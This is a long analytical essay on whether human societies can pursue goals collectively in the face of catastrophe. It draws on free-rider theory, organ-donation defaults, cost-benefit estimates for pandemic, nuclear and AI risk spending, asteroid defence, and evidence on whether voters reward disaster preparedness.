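# Whether collective human decision-making can pursue important goals in the face of catastrophe

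## What would it mean for humanity to pursue a goal?

Economists, political scientists and philosophers all study collective decision-making about catastrophe. They examine how groups of people, from a single town to all of humanity, decide what to do about dangers that could harm nearly all of them, and whether those decisions serve the goals that the members actually hold. Many people handle danger in their own lives fairly well. A homeowner pays for fire insurance every year, and a smoker may quit after a bad scan, even though quitting is unpleasant. Yet a society of such people can hear from its own experts that a dangerous disease is likely to arrive, agree that this would be terrible, and still let its stock of masks run down.

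Global catastrophic risks are risks of harm on a worldwide scale, up to and including human extinction. Most winters, catching influenza means a week in bed, but a new strain that spread as easily and killed far more often would be a disaster on every continent. Protection against such a strain is a public good, which means that, like street lighting, it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, such as listening to a donor-funded radio station every morning without ever donating.

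In a collective action problem, each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. The economist Thomas Schelling found one in ice hockey. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which helps him win, so players left to themselves didn't wear helmets. But when nobody wears one, the advantage disappears and all the players are at greater risk of injury. Almost all of them would have voted in a secret ballot for a rule requiring helmets.

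Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, explains how a group gets into such a position over a public good. If the others pay, a member gets the good free, and if they don't, his contribution alone won't produce it, so either way he does better to keep his money. In the simplest version, a contribution costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* members. The group gains whenever *nb* > *c*, but the contributor gains only if *b* > *c*. With a cost of 10, a benefit of 1 each and a thousand members, each contribution would bring the group 1,000 in benefits, but no self-interested member makes it because he would get back only 1. David Hume argued in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he drops out, whereas a thousand people will each look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden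 on others".

Climate change poses different problems for nations and for individuals. Cullity points out that it is a free rider problem among nations, which persist for centuries and will all end up worse off than if they had all cut their emissions. But people who are old and rich today leave most of the harm to the young and the unborn, and would gain nothing by restraint even if their whole generation joined in. He calls this worse than a collective action problem. A society can therefore fail to address a catastrophe even if none of its living members miscalculates or cheats the others.

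### The reform that everyone thought impossible

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser gave an early and influential statement of the pessimistic view of how humanity copes with such problems. At the time he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from artificial intelligence. MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* describes a meeting where prominent people from science, technology, finance and politics traded big ideas for improving the world. Somebody proposed that countries copy one another's best practices, for instance by making people organ donors unless they opt out. Everyone found the idea boring because it was so obviously right, agreed that it could never happen, and moved on. At a similar gathering, Muehlhauser asked some economists how to get policy-makers to adopt textbook economics. They laughed and said that they probably couldn't.

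Muehlhauser concluded, "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly any job a human can, and a self-improving one would do its own AI research. He reasoned that if people cannot manage something as easy as changing the donor form, they will hardly manage something much harder.

Switching to an opt-out default for organ donation was never impossible. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) classed 39 countries as having an opt-out default, 24 of which had switched before 1995. After the essay was published, Wales followed in 2015, England and the Netherlands in 2020, Scotland in 2021, and Northern Ireland in 2023. The Dutch bill passed by the smallest possible majority (Jansen, Williment and colleagues, 2022, *Changing to an Opt Out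 System for Organ Donation*).

For another, the reform seems to do much less than the people at that meeting supposed. The advice relies heavily on a 2003 comparison of eleven European countries, in which consent averaged 98% under opt-out and about 15% under opt-in. But the 98% counted people who had not objected, not organs donated. Dallacker and colleagues followed deceased donations over time in five countries that switched and found no rise they could attribute to the change. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six switching countries with eighteen that kept opt-in. The 7% rise in deceased donors could easily be chance, but the 29% fall in living donors probably wasn't. Their surveys and experiments suggest that under opt-out, people more readily believe the supply of organs is already sufficient, and so feel less need to offer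 a kidney to a friend or a stranger.

Neither of the two most recent large switches to opt-out organ donation has clearly raised consent. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of English families who agreed to donation when staff approached them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The fall shouldn't all be blamed on the law, since the pandemic and a collapse in public regard for the health service came at the same time, and a government-commissioned evaluation thought the law an unlikely cause. In the Netherlands more of the approached families now agree, but partly because staff no longer approach the families of people who registered a "no". Measured over all potential donors, Dutch consent moved from about 34% to about 36%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. *Does changing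 defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) read the older literature more favourably, concluding that consent, donation and transplant rates are all higher under opt-out, though it too called the default one factor among many. Studies that track countries through a switch seem the better guide, because countries with opt-out defaults also differ from others in hospitals, road deaths, religion and much else.

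The standard example of a civilization too incompetent to adopt an obvious solution is therefore a case in which many countries adopted it and it mostly didn't work. This shows how easily a confident observer can mistake a hard problem for an easy one that other people are too foolish to solve. It doesn't refute Muehlhauser, who could have picked a better example, and a pessimist might even use this one to argue that governments legislate on thin evidence.

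Muehlhauser was more careful than his best-known line suggests. He wrote that the question of civilizational competence was unsettled and would take at least a book to settle, if it could be settled at all. His own pessimism came from many rough impressions of what people succeed and fail at, rather than from a single argument or trend. He also named cases on the other side, above all the phase-out of CFCs (the refrigerant gases that thin the ozone layer) and the avoidance of all-out nuclear war, "if only barely". He proposed studying the shape and difficulty of the problem separately from the competence of the civilization that has to face it, and added that neither is a single quantity. A problem may be technically hard but politically easy, or the reverse, and a country may have excellent engineers and a deadlocked legislature.

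### Futures that nobody chose

Muehlhauser's question presupposes that humanity can have a goal and pursue it. History gives one reason for doubt. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The standard is what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could. A compromise that leaves everyone a bit unhappy still counts as chosen, and so does competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

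His main example is farming. A given piece of land feeds more people under the plough than under hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when the two kinds of society fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history; Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody made the decision. (He offers this account of how farming spread as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, no more.)

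Assadi sees three ways people might still choose. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a ruler. In Alanya, Turkey, for example, licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as some island foragers could until farmers had ships that could reach them.

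If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no numbers. As an illustration, someone who answers 80%, 60% and 70% is committed to a probability of at least 34%. This figure assumes that humanity has not already died out or lost power to uncontrolled AI. To drop that assumption, she must lower the figure to account for the chance that either has happened.

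The weakest part of Assadi's argument is the assumption that competition weeds out uncompetitive practices. He notes that many survive today, such as tighter restrictions on nuclear power than on coal. He replies that this is temporary, because wealth per head cannot grow for ever and technology is currently changing too fast for competition to eliminate them. That may be right over millennia, but governments must decide about pandemics or weapons within a few decades, and over that period competition might leave them enough room to choose. He also grants that coordination is not enough for choosing, because people would also have to know where their choices lead, and he warns that a world government strong enough to stop unwanted competition could become a tyranny that left nowhere outside its control.

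Ben Garfinkel, writing as bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more discouraging conclusion from the same history. He argues that no one decided that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common, and that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong. If so, steering the whole course of history is the wrong standard for judging whether humanity can pursue a goal, because every society has failed it, including those that built sewers and wiped out diseases.

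A collective pursues a goal when its members, or the institutions that act for them, hold an aim, act in ways that the aim explains, and change course when results fall short. This does not require a single mind or unanimous wishes. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on when people could deliberately steer the long-term future, gives the moon landing and the eradication of smallpox as examples of projects that people planned and carried out. It treats foresight, concern for the distant future and the ability to coordinate as things that humanity has to some degree. That seems right, and the useful question is how much of each is needed to deal with a particular danger.

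### The argument, and what would count as failure

Muehlhauser's worry, joined to the contrast between the homeowner and her society, comes to this:

1. Individuals pursue the goals that matter to them competently.
2. Collectives do not, when catastrophe threatens.
3. Governing powerful AI needs collective competence of that kind.
4. So humans are unlikely to govern powerful AI well.

The conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3, while premise 1 helps identify the source of the problem. If individuals handle rare dangers well but groups handle them badly, the fault lies in how people combine their decisions, and better institutions might fix it. If individuals also handle rare dangers badly, institutions may be compensating for their members' weaknesses rather than causing the failure. Premise 2 cannot mean "never", because countries cooperated to phase out CFCs. If it means something like "usually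 not, for problems this hard", the conclusion depends on whether AI is more like the problems humanity has failed to solve or the ones it has solved.

Premise 2 also requires a standard of failure beyond the observer's disapproval, because a society that spends little on asteroid defence may simply care about other things. Three tests avoid this problem.

One test of whether a society is pursuing a goal compares what it spends on the goal with what its members would pay. Suppose a thousand residents would each give $50 for a flood barrier that costs $20,000. Together they value it at $50,000, so if the town doesn't build it, the town has failed them by their own standards. The test is hard to apply because someone has to find out what people would actually pay, and it leaves out anyone not yet born.

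A society can also fail by ignoring knowledge it already has, but the organ-donation story shows why that knowledge has to be real. Whether a society failed in this way depends on what the evidence supported at the time, because in hindsight every ignored warning looks decisive and the false alarms that officials were right to ignore are easy to overlook.

Governments also miss goals they have formally adopted. This failure is the easiest to document, because the goal and its date are written down, but also the easiest to misread. A government may sign a target it never meant to reach, in which case missing it is evidence about the government's sincerity, or it may set a target so low that reaching it proves little.

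A society could pass all three through luck rather than competence. If a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each year, a society has about a 60% chance of avoiding it for fifty years. If the annual chance is 2%, that falls to about 36%. Fifty years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that anyone managed the danger well. Better evidence is whether people noticed near misses and fixed what had gone wrong, and whether the outcome depended on one person's good judgement.

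Judging difficulty raises a similar issue. Civilizational competence is how well a society's institutions together handle a problem of a given difficulty, so success at an easy problem or failure at a nearly impossible one reveals little about it. If we grade difficulty by the result, calling ozone depletion easy because governments dealt with it and climate change hard because they haven't, no record can ever count for or against anybody. We have to judge difficulty from features that were visible beforehand, such as how many parties must agree, what prevention costs each of them, how soon it brings benefits, and whether they get a second try. According to MIRI's essay, people typically get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures. A town that floods every decade, for example, has had that sort of practice.

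## Do societies spend too little on preventing catastrophe?

We can judge spending to prevent pandemics or nuclear war the same way as the town's flood barrier only if we know what people would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided.

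### What people pay for safety

If 10,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. This is not a sum for which any of them would agree to die, since each is only paying to avoid a small risk, as people do when they pay extra for a safer car.

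Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of finding such figures. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or they can observe how much people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for servicing a nuclear reactor. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Wages are an imperfect guide because workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are or may have no better offer.

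In a country of 340 million people, a measure that lowers by 1 in 1,000 the chance that everyone dies would save 340,000 lives on average. At $10 million per life, it would be worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per inhabitant. Governments give less weight to later benefits. At a discount rate of 7% a year, which is at the high end of what US regulators have used, the same benefit arriving in ten years would be worth about $1.7 trillion.

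### A $400 billion package

Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, applied this arithmetic to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They use "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much narrower meaning than usual. They take their odds mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these estimates give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

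Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost the United States about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. More than half is for a biodefence programme requested by the Biden administration, which includes better masks and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. Most of the rest is for a network of stations that would look for unfamiliar pathogens in rivers and wastewater. Nuclear risk and AI safety would each get up to $10 billion. The body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention would get $80 million a year.

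Suppose the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think the true reduction is closer to 0.5 points. With that figure, the Department's central value of $11.8 million a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are twenty times the cost.

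Their argument therefore doesn't need longtermism, the view that people today should be especially concerned about humanity's distant future. They think governments couldn't use the usual longtermist argument anyway. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, even a tiny cut in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, and voters would vote out a government that acted on this.

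The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it isn't a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. That is only a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's odds are right, but a third if the true risk is a tenth of what he thinks, which would be hard to achieve.

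The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't rely on guesses about events that have never happened. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and by one estimate costs the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

American spending on biosecurity, by contrast, was about $3 billion in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley judge much of it ill-suited to the worst threats. COVID-19 changed this little. The PREVENT Pandemics Act contained about $2 billion of new money, and another $2.7 billion was dropped when President Biden's Build Back Better bill was cut down to the Inflation Reduction Act. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, but this rests on an estimate for 2020 and is a poor guide to current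 spending. The biosecurity figure is also old, although the budget would have to have grown about tenfold to match what they propose.

### How much of national income?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what share of national income this way of thinking would justify for AI alone. At $10 million a life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the $85,000 or so that the US economy produces per head in a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds a model around a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety. AI will arrive whatever she does. At the end of a period of about ten years it either kills everyone or it doesn't, once and for all, and money spent in the meantime lowers the chance. She cares only about her own life, which is worth some 180 years of average consumption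 to her. She should go on buying safety until another dollar does her as much good when she consumes it:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, and effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

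In the full model, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. With these inputs, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most cases.

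Jones gives a quick test for when to spend nothing. The score is the value of removing all the removable risk (0.6 years of GDP in the main case), multiplied by the share of that risk that one year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) and by the number of years in the period (10). A score below 1 means it is best to spend nothing, and the main case scores 3.

The multiplication by ten in the March 2025 draft looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does, but they also cost ten times as much. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, while Jones values removing all of the removable risk at only about 60%. Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the score to 0.3, and optimal spending in the model would then be zero. A higher risk would make spending worthwhile again. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential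 risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at 5% the corrected score would be 1.5.

So the huge percentages shouldn't carry much weight, and the two papers also disagree about how much a given sum would reduce the risk. The $400 billion package is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's main case, that sum would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume (though their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war). Their assumption is easier to believe for the first well-chosen projects, because so little has been done, while Jones's may be more accurate for spending in the trillions. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

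The same method can also justify taking risks. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones asked how large a one-time chance of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, because people who put a high value on staying alive will accept some danger for the chance of a longer life. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds growth from sources other than advanced AI and the option of pausing deployment to work on safety. It finds that including growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

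### Why it may be wrong to avert everything

A defender of present budgets could reply that preventing one catastrophe leaves less money for preventing others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that each of several disasters can be worth averting when considered alone, even if averting all of them is not.

In their example, two disasters are certain to strike later unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare is −(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later), so a given loss hurts more the poorer people already are. Numbers closer to zero are better.

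| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

With both disasters on the way, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to stop one of them, so either is worth preventing at a cost of 35%. But paying for one leaves them with 65% of their original consumption. Paying for the other would cut that to 42% today in order to raise later consumption from 32.5% to 42%, and the sacrifice now outweighs the gain. For the same reason, they would give up at most 60% to stop both, less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts. An official who assessed each project separately would approve both and leave the public worse off than if she had approved only one.

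Prevention measures can also make one another less useful, as Shulman and Thornley point out. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escaped germ has a 10% chance of destroying civilization, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of escape, and early detection might halve the chance that an escape ends in disaster. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

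This is a good reason not to set total spending by adding up every catastrophe lobby's figures. It is a weak defence of what governments spend now, because the effect depends on size. Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works for projects that are small relative to the economy, provided there aren't too many of them. The $400 billion package comes to about 0.14% of American GDP a year, whereas people in their example give up 35% of their consumption. The threat of other disasters also makes each one more worth averting. In the example, people would give up only 33% to stop a disaster if it were the only one coming.

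Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, guessing how often each would occur, how much damage it would do and how much it would cost to prevent. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should avert mega-viruses, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If it is strongly averse, it should drop bioterrorism and storms and avert a climate catastrophe instead, because that is unlikely to come soon but would do enormous damage. Martin and Pindyck stress that the numbers are rough and that the lists shouldn't be taken as advice. Still, either list would cost more than a tenth of all consumption for ever, so it is hard to use the sceptics' best model to defend a biosecurity budget of $3 billion.

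### Guesses, and lives that may not add up

All these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can check against a record. Even for nuclear weapons, which have existed for eighty years, Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. They admit that AI researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording changed slightly. Such guesses can be too low as easily as too high, so the uncertainty doesn't show that the true risks are small. But it does favour measures that are worth their cost for familiar dangers alone, such as another COVID-19, over measures that are worth it only if a particular forecast is right.

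A value measured on small risks may also mislead when economists apply it to large ones. A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and very few people have $10 million. This is a bigger problem for Jones, who values avoiding a 1% risk at more than a year's average income, than for Shulman and Thornley, whose package lowers each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000. At their lowest value for preventing a death, that reduction is worth about $3,900 per person, and the package costs about $1,200 per person, spread over ten years.

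Others think that scaling harm in proportion to the size of the loss understates how bad catastrophe is. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because nobody can recover from total ruin. It treats the harm as infinite and concludes that no finite benefit could make up for it. The point about recovery is persuasive, but infinite harm is a poor guide for a budget. Any chance of ruin, however remote, would justify spending everything, and a government facing two such dangers would have no way to choose between them.

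Shulman and Thornley suggest a more modest way to account for the future, by asking people what they would pay to protect it. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges where a few survivors could start again. People's views on extinction seem easy to shift. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences.

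The case looks strong for the United States to spend tens of billions of dollars more a year on specific precautions, above all against pandemics. The case for spending several per cent of GDP on AI risk depends on the danger being high and on knowing how to spend the money to reduce it, and neither is settled.

### The asteroid exception

The United States has set out to find asteroids large enough to threaten civilization, although they strike so rarely that nobody has ever seen it happen. According to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*, Congress required NASA in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and by 2009 the agency was close to doing so. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, to practise deflecting one. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) reported that the programme, DART, cost $324.5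 million and that planetary defence was to keep receiving $142.7 million a year, $55 million more than NASA had asked for.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids above 140 metres by 2020, and authorised $20 million a year for the first two years. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate vote. A report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) found that the administration had requested no new funds for the goal and Congress had provided none. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it couldn't afford to meet the deadline, according to Scientific American's *When the Sky Falls, Where Will NASA Be?* In 2022 Congress was still pressing NASA to finish the search.

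Even the later budget looks small compared with the $1 billion a year that the astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Boslough (2019), says asteroid risk justifies. His figure assumes that an impact kills a billion people every few million years. Boslough calls it a ballpark figure. It should also fall as the search continues, because each large asteroid that astronomers find to be on a safe path lowers the estimated risk.

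Spending on asteroids seems to be an exception to Wiener's (2016) well-known account, in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, of why societies neglect rare catastrophes. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, says that societies can overcome such tragedies by learning from experience. A catastrophe that has never happened gives them no experience to learn from. People also find it hard to picture, and they go numb at the number of deaths. The threat of punishment deters nobody if no court would be left to impose it. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with dangers that people have lived through. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, borrows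 Wiener's phrase and adds that governments run from one crisis to the next and wait for decades of scientific agreement before acting on a danger that may not leave them that much time.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because no one has experienced a civilization-ending impact. Experience doesn't reliably lead to funding either, as the small sums for pandemic prevention after COVID-19 show. Wiener's account does fit some of the details. Films have given people a picture of an asteroid impact, which they lack for most other disasters. There has also been at least one small real example, in 2013, when a rock about 20 metres across exploded over Russia without warning. According to the Richmond Fed, it damaged thousands of buildings and injured as many as 1,500 people.

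*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a theoretical paper on extinction risk and patience, offers a different explanation. A long-term investment is worth less if humanity may not be around to enjoy the benefits, so the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. This runs against Martin and Pindyck's finding that other dangers make each one more worth averting. The results differ because Martin and Pindyck's disasters leave survivors, who are poorer and so value what remains more highly, while extinction leaves no one. But a general loss of patience would discourage asteroid defence as much as pandemic defence, so it doesn't explain why Congress treated them differently. The argument also applies mainly to benefits that arrive late, whereas the measures Shulman and Thornley propose would mostly benefit people alive now.

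Asteroids seem to differ from other risks in more practical ways. Finding them is cheap, at about 40 cents per American per year in 2022, and no industry depends on them for income. The United States can search the sky without waiting for other countries to agree. Progress is also easy to measure. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* (2013) explains that scientists can estimate how many asteroids of each size exist and track how many they have found. Congress could therefore set a target of finding 90% and ask NASA about its progress each year. Nobody can count the engineered viruses that a laboratory inspection prevented, so a legislator who votes for inspections cannot show comparable results for the money.

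## Do voters and politicians have reason to pay for prevention?

If voters rewarded legislators simply for taking precautions, a legislator could vote for laboratory inspections even if they produced no visible results. Political scientists can check whether voters reward precautions against floods and storms, because these disasters often hit American counties, people there vote for a president every four years, and federal records list what the government spent in each county and why.

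### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, collected data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending in almost all of the 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Disasters caused about $16.5 billion of damage a year, and the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. The 2004 figure drops to 1 cent without the grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism.

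Comparing a flood-prone county in Louisiana with a dry one in Nevada would reveal little, because the two differ in so much else. Healy and Malhotra instead compared each county with itself at other elections, after allowing for national swings:

vote share = county's usual level + national swing + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + error

The vote share is for the president's party. Damage and spending cover the three years before the election. Both enter as logarithms, so an extra dollar per person counts for less in a county that already receives a lot.

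Disaster relief wins votes for the president's party. If a county's relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rises by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of the same amount of relief.

Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it paid for a town to clear its debris. This might explain why preparedness spending wins no votes, since nearly all of it goes to things that a whole community shares. But Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this properly, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. They did find that voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit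 probably doesn't explain the lack of votes. Voters didn't reward the largest projects either.

### Where the $15 comes from

Voters have reason to pay for preparedness only if it reduces damage. Healy and Malhotra tested this by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles totaled $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million. Each extra dollar was therefore associated with $7.37 less damage within a single cycle.

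A levee also protects people after the next election. Healy and Malhotra assumed that such works lose 6% of their value a year, and they discounted future savings by 4% a year. Over four years the two together shrink the savings to about 68% of what they were in the cycle before. The total, with the first cycle also discounted, is

$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …)

which they report as about $15.

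This figure is a rough estimate. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range from about $3 to about $27. Officials presumably carry out the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would also do less good than the average one. Still, even $3 per dollar would be a good return. At $15, spending another dollar per American would bring a net gain of about $4 billion.

The voting result has its own weakness, because the government didn't hand out the money at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief, about 1.8% more for each extra percentage point. The comparison controls for the previous vote, but a county might already have been moving towards the president's party while his officials used relief to win votes there. Preparedness spending was also tiny, usually a dollar or two per person over three years, and few voters can have known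 about it. Most importantly, the data record how people voted, not necessarily what they wanted.

Rewarding relief can be reasonable, too. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) points out that a disaster gives voters new information about the person in office, so even rational voters will change their votes after one. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make it Rain?*, found that voters punish presidents and governors for storm damage but respond more strongly to what those leaders do about it. The lack of reward for preparedness still needs explaining. Malhotra himself argued on Good Authority, a politics site, that the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic because voters don't reward politicians for being ready.

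### What people say they want

Perhaps voters don't want prevention, or they want it but don't notice when a government provides it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want and so never offer much prevention.

Survey evidence suggests that voters don't oppose spending on prevention. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. From 1985 to 2010, by contrast, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. The 48% shouldn't be taken literally, because people without a firm opinion may just split a sum evenly, but it doesn't suggest opposition.

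Bechtel and Mannino also asked about an imaginary dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage, randomly setting its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. People were more supportive of prevention when told that it was less expensive or more effective, and the effect was about the same across party lines. Patient people were more willing to invest. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference to support, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured this by people's own accounts or by records of where disasters had struck. This casts some doubt on the theory that societies neglect rare catastrophes because they lack experience of them, since even experience of ordinary disasters doesn't seem to make people more supportive of prevention.

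The most direct test is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Before the survey mentioned either, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief, so people don't seem to have made up the opinion to please the researchers.

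Gilens and colleagues then described a governor running for re-election. In some versions he had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, in some he had done so to pay for relief, and in others he had refused to spend more, to spare people the cost. Spending more on prevention helped him 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for him by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

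That is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections. This may be because the survey told people what the governor had spent, which real voters rarely know. Survey respondents also don't have to pay for the spending they support. Gilens and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in state ballots and found eleven measures between 1990 and 2022 in which legislatures asked voters to approve money purely for disaster prevention. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with about 75% of all such measures. Eleven is a small number, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, when supporters could expect to win. Still, voters would be unlikely to approve nine of the eleven if they had no interest in prevention.

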